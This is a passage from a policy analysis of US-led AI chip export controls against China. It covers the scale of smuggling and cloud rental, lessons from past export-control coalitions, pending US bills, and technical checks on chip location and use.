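On March 19, 2026, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro, including one of its co-founders. The indictment does not name Super Micro. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China through orders worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say the servers went to a front company that could not have used so many, and that most then went on to China through brokers. Their most specific claim about deliveries covers $510 million of servers in April and May 2025.

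Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed diverted the remaining 50,000 to China, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected its premises with Singapore's police. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary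 Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

If Trump is right about the delay, the Megaspeed case involved under-contribution as well as leakage, because the coalition's leader held back enforcement to protect its relations with the target country.

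The other American cases are much smaller. The company Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China, in a case that ended in a plea deal. Another case, against ALX Solutions, involves about 1,600.

### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

Singapore and Malaysia have done more to stop smuggling than the public-good model predicts for transit countries, though usually after American pressure or press reports.

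Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final destination of roughly $390 million of servers. In November 2026 it confirmed that it had also investigated Megaspeed for possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia that might have gone on elsewhere. The suspected offence in both cases is lying about the shipment, which Singapore can prosecute under its own law without adopting the American controls.

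Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that a task force would tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting or transhipping American AI chips. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The exporter had declared them as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The servers' value was less than half a percent of the gap in the trade records for 2024 and 2025.

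Illegal shipments are hard to notice among so many legal ones. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new plant in the Malaysian state of Johor could ship up to 5,000 racks of servers a month. The 72 seized servers would fill only a few racks.

Malaysia also stands to lose from a reputation for smuggling, because it wants foreign companies to build data centres there. Access to American chips should therefore be a strong reward for good enforcement. But five months after the seizure, Washington put Malaysia among the five countries whose imports of advanced chips generally need a licence, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there.

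### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips without importing them by renting processors in a foreign data centre over the internet. American law controls chip exports, but until November 2026 it placed almost no limits on who could use the chips remotely. Tan (2026) wrote in May, in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, that such rentals were legal even when the data centre was in the United States.

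Chinese companies have rented chips abroad on a large scale. The start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia.

Chip renters can carry their data abroad instead of sending it over the internet. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models there and planned to take them home. Malaysia said it was checking the report.

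The remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released in mid-November 2026 closes part of this gap. It applies to the export of chips rather than to the rental itself, and its limit for a data centre's Chinese-headquartered customers is the computing power of about 750 H200s. Data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must also identify their users. In December 2026 the position is roughly this:

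- **Below the limit,** a foreign data centre may rent restricted chips to Chinese companies without triggering the new licence.
- **Above it,** new chips need a licence, and existing data centres have until about mid-February 2027 to get one.
- **In the United States,** Chinese companies may still rent, because a sale of chips to a company operating there is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let officials treat remote use as an export. It has passed the House but is not law.

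The limit is low by the standards of AI developers. If 10,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven months, as estimated earlier, 750 would need around twelve years. Tencent's Japanese contract is about 50 times the limit. If officials enforce the rule, it will end large foreign rentals except those they license, but Chinese companies may then turn to data centres in the United States.

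Enforcement will depend on cloud companies identifying their customers, and Tan notes that shell companies make this difficult. Tan also describes a case for letting some rentals continue. American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese customers of American cloud companies, and Washington can use the threat of a ban only once. A ban could also push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips.

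Under the new rule, Japanese and Southeast Asian data centres may lose Chinese customers while American ones may keep theirs. None of these data centres broke any control by renting out chips before November, so their earlier contracts came from a gap in the rules rather than from fraud.

### How much the leaks add

Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the computing power China had acquired by the end of 2025. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and the estimated 660,000 smuggled ones increased that by about 55 percent.

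| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production through 2025 | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Huawei's expected production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s and similar chips that Washington had approved for China by May 2026 | about 880,000 |
| Nvidia's expected sales worldwide in 2026 | 23 million |

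Smuggling brought China about three times as much computing power as the H20s it bought legally before the April 2025 ban, which totaled about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling adds only about 3 percentage points. Epoch AI's customs data, which cover 2022 to late 2026, give China a similar share of about 10 percent, compared with 72 percent for the United States.

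ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates a larger total for China, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would be closer to a quarter of that total.

If algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the 55 percent more computing power from the extra chips equals about three months of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's full range gives between six weeks and six months. These figures assume that smuggled chips were spread evenly among Chinese developers, so a company that bought most of them would have gained more.

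Epoch AI reports that leaked chips resold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company paying those prices got between half and two-thirds of the computing power that an American company could buy with the same budget.

Some of China's own AI chip production also relied on foreign parts that the controls were meant to stop. According to the House committee, the American government assessed that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. Huawei could make so many in large part because it had foreign dies and memory. Controls on finished chips therefore lose some of their effect if dies or memory still reach China.

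Two legal channels, approved sales and cloud rentals, could have supplied China with more computing power than smuggling did. If China had accepted all the chips that Washington had approved by May 2026, they would have added more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The rental market is even larger. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents of American chips are available to rent worldwide. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of these, they would have the use of 900,000, and customs checks could not prevent it.

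## Which rules and incentives kept coalitions working

Past coalitions differed in what they restricted, who bore the cost and how they dealt with cheating. Comparing them is the best guide to which rules might help the chip coalition, but only a rough one, because there are few cases, each coalition had several rules at once, and governments tend to accept strict rules when they already want to cooperate.

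### What a good compliance record can hide

Members can obey a coalition's rules without cooperating much if the rules require little of them. In the early 1990s several scholars noticed that governments kept most of their treaty promises although they were rarely punished for breaking them, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. They called an agreement deeper the further it moves members from what they would otherwise do. Members gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement.

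The earlier example of two exporters, Big and Little, shows why. Under the weakest-link rule, each withholds 4 units of exports without any agreement. If they sign an agreement to withhold 4, both will comply and nothing will change. If they agree on 5, Little would gain $0.11 billion by withholding only 4. That gain would be $0.38 billion if they agreed on 6, and $0.76 billion if they agreed on 7, the best level for the two together. The penalty needed to keep Little compliant therefore rises faster than the denial it secures.

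CoCom's members openly overrode the committee only about a dozen times in 30 years, but for most of that time its list covered goods they were largely willing to restrict anyway. European and Japanese officials told American researchers that little would change without CoCom. The record therefore shows that a modest agreement can last without penalties, but it is weak evidence that a demanding one could.

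The 2023 chip agreement was somewhat deeper. The Dutch government had already stopped exports of extreme ultraviolet machines, so that part required no change, but it had not restricted immersion machines before Washington asked. Orders for two of the newly restricted models then fell to zero. Nobody has shown that the Netherlands or Japan broke its word, but the agreement left out most servicing and many tools, and Dutch and Japanese sales to China grew. An American official who expects allies to obey much broader controls because they complied well with these for three years is making the mistake that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

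### Choosing what to restrict

A narrow control list costs each member fewer sales and gives licensing officers fewer cases to check. The National Academies panel credited CoCom's relative effectiveness partly to its focus on named countries and goods. Members kept a list of around 150 items for over a decade, but they cut the much longer Korean War list soon after the armistice. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which names no target, struggle to agree on new items. These cases all suggest that narrow controls last longer, but fear of war was also fading when CoCom's members cut the long list, which may also explain the cuts. Members also comply more readily with a short list partly because it requires less of them.

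A list can also be too narrow. When the Dutch restricted ASML's three best immersion machines, Chinese factories bought the next model down. In 1991, the National Academies panel proposed a useful test: control only goods that no one outside the members and fully cooperating countries could supply. By that test, a chip list should include older immersion machines but not tools that Chinese companies already make well. The MATCH Act applies a similar test to much of its list, then adds several kinds of machine whether or not they pass.

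Governments under pressure at home also need a way to make an otherwise prohibited trade without leaving the coalition. CoCom's exceptions and national interest declarations allowed this, as did Hungary's exemption from the EU's oil embargo. European governments had no such option in 1982, and they openly defied Reagan's pipeline sanctions.

Each exception lets some goods through and encourages other members to ask for their own. CoCom's exceptions grew about tenfold in real terms in ten years, and France apparently skipped the exceptions procedure when it sold the metal-forming presses. Such procedures probably helped to keep members in, since governments that had one used it instead of leaving. It is less certain that coalitions with exceptions deny more goods overall. When a government asks in advance, the other members at least learn what is being sold, which they don't when it issues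 a national licence.

Published targets let voters and allies see who is falling short. The clearest evidence that they influence spending comes from NATO, where ten allies reported spending almost exactly the target of 2 percent of GDP on defense for 2025. But most allies had ignored the target for years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so publicity seems to strengthen an existing motive.

CoCom worked in secret, and so does the chip coalition. CSIS noted that the Dutch government could switch from judging licence applications case by case to presuming refusal without publishing the change. It could also switch back. Secrecy may protect the Netherlands from Chinese retaliation, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a licensing office is strict or lenient. Members could publish figures that reveal less about any one customer, such as how many applications they refuse and how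 many inspectors they employ.

### Sharing the cost

Lisa Martin found that other governments join sanctions more readily when the leading country bears heavy costs, and the start of the chip controls fits that finding. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, and within four months the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow. But going first does not guarantee that others will follow. When Carter gave up American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Argentina took them over within months.

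A leader's sacrifice may therefore help to recruit members without being enough to keep them. It can also lose its effect if the leader seeks exceptions for itself. CoCom cooperation weakened in the 1970s, when the United States was requesting about half the exceptions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets Washington's relaxation of the H200 rules in January as a sign that it is more broadly willing to replace strict exclusion with "managed access". An ally could reasonably ask for the same for its own machines.

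The theory supports paying the members that lose most, but few clean tests exist. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Turkey shut the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to its coast. American officials then organised donors who pledged more than $10 billion to Turkey, Egypt and Jordan, the countries the embargo hurt most. Turkey let trucks bring in Iraqi diesel but kept the pipeline shut until 1996, when the United Nations allowed Iraq to sell limited amounts of oil. Jordan kept buying Iraqi oil.

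Turkey had closed the pipeline before the donors pledged anything, and it wanted American goodwill for other reasons. Compensation probably made Turkey's loss easier to bear, but it did not prevent smaller sanctions violations. Nobody compensated Argentina in 1980, and it accepted a better offer from Moscow.

Compensation for chip controls would have to reach companies as well as governments, because a grant to the Dutch government would not help ASML's optics supplier, Zeiss. According to Xinhua, Zeiss has warned that the MATCH Act would put a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies.

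To prevent backfill, members have to promise not to make sales that another member has refused. CoCom went further by letting any member veto a sale of listed goods. In the groups that control missile technology and the ingredients of chemical weapons, members consult the government that refused a sale before approving the same one. EU governments must also do this, but they can still approve the sale. Wassenaar members only have to report such a sale afterwards.

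The exporters' promise in 1980 not to replace American grain had no procedure or penalty behind it and lasted only a few months. This is good evidence that a bare promise is too weak when several countries sell the same product. There is less evidence about how well the consultation rules work, because governments keep refusals confidential. These rules also depend on a common list of controlled goods. If the United States bans exports of a tool that Japanese law does not control, Japan has no legal basis to stop its companies from selling it.

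### Finding and punishing cheats

CoCom had no inspectors, and it took years for anyone outside the Soviet Union to learn that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had broken the rules. The National Academies panel later recommended that buyers be required, as a condition of the sale, to agree to possible visits to their premises, some of them unannounced. Members' own officers, joint teams, the exporter or private inspectors could carry them out. The panel expected relations with Moscow to improve when it proposed this, and getting inspectors into a Chinese chip factory would be much harder.

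Checks in third countries are more practical. Without Nvidia's count of the processors at Megaspeed's sites, the missing 50,000 might have gone unnoticed. The evidence that inspections find leaks is therefore fairly strong, but there is less reason to think that they keep governments loyal. Drezner blamed the collapse of sanctions coalitions mainly on governments that openly changed course, which can be seen without inspections.

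Some rewards for membership also make inspection harder. CoCom's members planned to drop licences for trade among themselves, and the National Academies panel warned that this would sharply reduce the paper trail that enforcement officers relied on. Several governments with weak controls found out that a sensitive machine was entering their country only because the importer had to apply for a certificate. A chip coalition that offered its members licence-free trade would have the same problem, unless sellers kept a registry.

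When a company cheats, the leading country can punish it without breaking up the alliance. The prospect of losing American sales frightened Toshiba far more than a $15,700 fine, and Japan tightened its export law. The Battle Act's penalty was a cutoff of aid to governments, and no president ever imposed it. Washington also punished firms in the 1982 pipeline dispute, but had to lift the penalties within months because the firms' own governments had ordered them to deliver.

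The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest fairly strongly that penalties on firms work when the home government agrees that the sale was wrong. That condition does not hold for most of ASML's sales to China, which are legal under Dutch law. According to Just Security, China gave itself the power in April 2026 to forbid foreign companies operating there from complying with extraterritorial rules it considers unjustified. ASML could then face punishment from either China or the United States for obeying the other.

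In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied villages and irrigation communities that had shared pastures, forests and water for generations. She observed that in the ones that lasted, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone cutting wood out of season could demand cash or saké. A small first penalty shows a neighbour who cheated in a bad year that others are watching, without driving them out of the group.

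No export-control coalition has tried graduated penalties between governments. The EU's procedure for members that break its law is similar in some ways, since the Commission begins with a formal letter and fines come only after a court case. The communities in Ostrom's study had 50 to 15,000 people who lived near each other, so the argument for copying them is the weakest of those considered here. But there was a gap between CoCom's penalties for a government that cheated, which were nonexistent, and the Senate's first response to Toshiba, which would have cost the company billions of dollars a year.

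### What the chip coalition has and lacks

Pax Silica, the governments' own controls and the bills before Congress each provide some of these features. The main bills in the table are the MATCH Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of newer Nvidia chips to China; and the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are.

| Feature | Pax Silica | National rules and the 2023 understanding | Pending US bills |
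|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow common list | Shared definitions, no control list | Similar for the most advanced tools only | A broad list that Washington would write |
| Leader bears costs first | A $250 million American contribution | Yes in 2022, less so since the H200 approvals | Would stop some American chip sales |
| Payments to the biggest losers | Investment not tied to lost exports | None | Incentives mentioned, no money |
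| Safety valve | Little need, since nothing binds members | Each government licenses its own exceptions | One waiver of up to 90 days |
| No undercutting | None | A promise not to backfill, with secret terms | American law would block the sales |
| Published target | None | None | A public American standard |
| Inspection and intelligence | Working groups and a planned cargo-checking platform | American checks with local help | Location checks on exported chips |
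| Penalties on firms | None | Yes, under each country's law | American penalties for allied firms |
| Penalties that grow | None | None between governments | None between governments |

The bills would mostly add detection and punishment. The largest gaps are compensation and joint decisions, which matter most if the allies disagree about terms. Under the MATCH Act, an ally that fell slightly short could lose control over its firms' licences just as an ally that did nothing would, unless American officials judged its rules to have the same practical effect.

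### A smaller successor to CoCom

Several analysts want a new committee for chip equipment alone. The version proposed in Just Security would begin with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, and later cover the rest of the chip supply chain. All six have something to withhold, unlike many of Pax Silica's signatories, and Russia would not be a member, so it could not veto new controls.

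The Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act could provide the starting point. It would direct the secretary of state to agree on a "shared set of objectives" with allies on export controls. These would cover equipment, materials, design software, skilled workers and chemicals, including the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, in which Japan is strong. The bill would require American officials to coordinate with allies but could not require any ally to join.

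The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the STRIDE Act in late April 2026, and there is no sign that it has moved further. In July, lawmakers chose three other chip bills for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists them as the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. The Just Security article describes the MATCH Act as the "sticks" and the STRIDE Act as the "carrots". Congress may therefore pass the threat without the forum in which allies could negotiate.

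If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December, its 150-day alignment period would end in late May 2027. That is very little time to found a committee, although CoCom began without a treaty. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on December 2 and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

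Supporters of the committee argue that it would also protect allied companies from China. If the Netherlands adopted the same rules as the United States, they say, American extraterritorial controls would be unnecessary, and China could not use its new regulations against ASML for obeying them. They may be right about the regulations, but China has other ways to retaliate, such as its controls on gallium and germanium.

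The hardest question is which exports members could veto. If a chip committee gave each member a veto, as CoCom did, the Dutch government could stop Nvidia from selling H200s to China. Washington would probably insist on leaving chips out, at least at first. But the H200 sales are one of the allies' main reasons for doubting American commitment. If the committee covered only chipmaking equipment, the allies would have to let other members veto their machine exports without getting a veto over the chip exports that bother them.

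A weaker rule that left the final decision to each government might be easier to accept. Members could agree on a short list, tell one another about refusals before rather than after a competing sale, and publish how many licences they grant. The Dutch could still approve a sale that Washington opposed, though everyone would know about it, so this rule would not satisfy the sponsors of the MATCH Act.

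### Checking where a chip is

A common list does little about chips that smugglers resell after a legal export. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports that Huang insisted Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

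A chip's response time can show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so for each millisecond that passes before the reply arrives, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away:

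distance ≤ (speed of light × response time) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the mainland. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. Real replies take longer, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre and cables do not run in straight lines.

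Timing a chip's replies to a server can prove that the chip is close but not that it is far away. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds could come from a chip 9,000 kilometres away or from one next door on a bad connection. A slow or missing reply is therefore a reason to visit the data centre, not proof of smuggling. The server's location also matters. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out China.

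The proof of location also depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracts it from the chip, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer the server while the processor runs in Shenzhen. Without the key, forwarding the server's question to Shenzhen would not work, because the reply would take too long. Even a perfect check cannot show where the chip will be tomorrow or who is using it, so a Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia would pass every time.

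The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require timed signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip as options. Timed signals would be much harder to fake than an attestation, which is a company's own statement that its chips are where they should be.

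Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would choose a security mechanism and have a year to require it on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The first version, from May 2025, allowed 180 days. Companies would also have to report chips that failed the check or showed signs of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be a surprise, so a dishonest data centre could prepare for them.

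In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia released its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional product in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors and supplies records for Commerce Department audits. Even if each of those processors had the computing power of five H100s, together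 they would equal about 2 percent of the computing power that Nvidia was expected to sell in 2026.

The tool is also weaker than a timed reply signed inside the chip. It relies on software that the customer manages, according to TechSpot, and estimates location from network and system data, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*. An honest cloud company can use it to find missing processors, but a front company that buys servers to resell them has a strong reason to remove it, although the missing reports would at least be suspicious.

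The Chip Security Act was not law in early December. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and negotiators were expected to release a final text in December. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three chip bills. The Senate Banking chair, Tim Scott, improved the bills' chances by supporting them on December 3. But the Act's requirement would apply to later exports and transfers, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken into China.

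### What a restraint coalition would need

Coalition members that agreed to limit their own AI training would need to know how chips are used as well as where they are. Belfield proposes that companies tell regulators about large training runs in advance and that big data centres send auditors anonymised reports on their chip use. Auditors could then compare the reports with a registry of who owns each chip and with what they find on site.

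Belfield describes a 2023 proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which might make the check acceptable to companies and rival governments.

Inspections would have to be frequent. At the speeds estimated earlier, 10,000 H200s would need about eleven months for a run of 10^26 operations, but 100,000 would need only about five weeks. A yearly audit could take place long after the larger cluster had finished the run. Lighter penalties for a first offence would also make less sense than in Ostrom's villages, because a single secret run could give a government what it wanted.

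Members would have to agree to lower the limit repeatedly as algorithms improve. If algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Each reduction in the limit would bring more data centres under inspection. Belfield concedes that the case for governing AI through compute weakens if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, make large clusters less necessary.

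AI chips have a more concentrated supply chain than nuclear goods, which would make a registry easier to run. One to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips, according to Belfield, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. But the registry would also have to include Huawei, whose chips Nvidia's tools cannot track and American law does not effectively control. China would have to let foreign auditors check Huawei's output and Chinese data centres, and the United States would have to accept the same checks at home.
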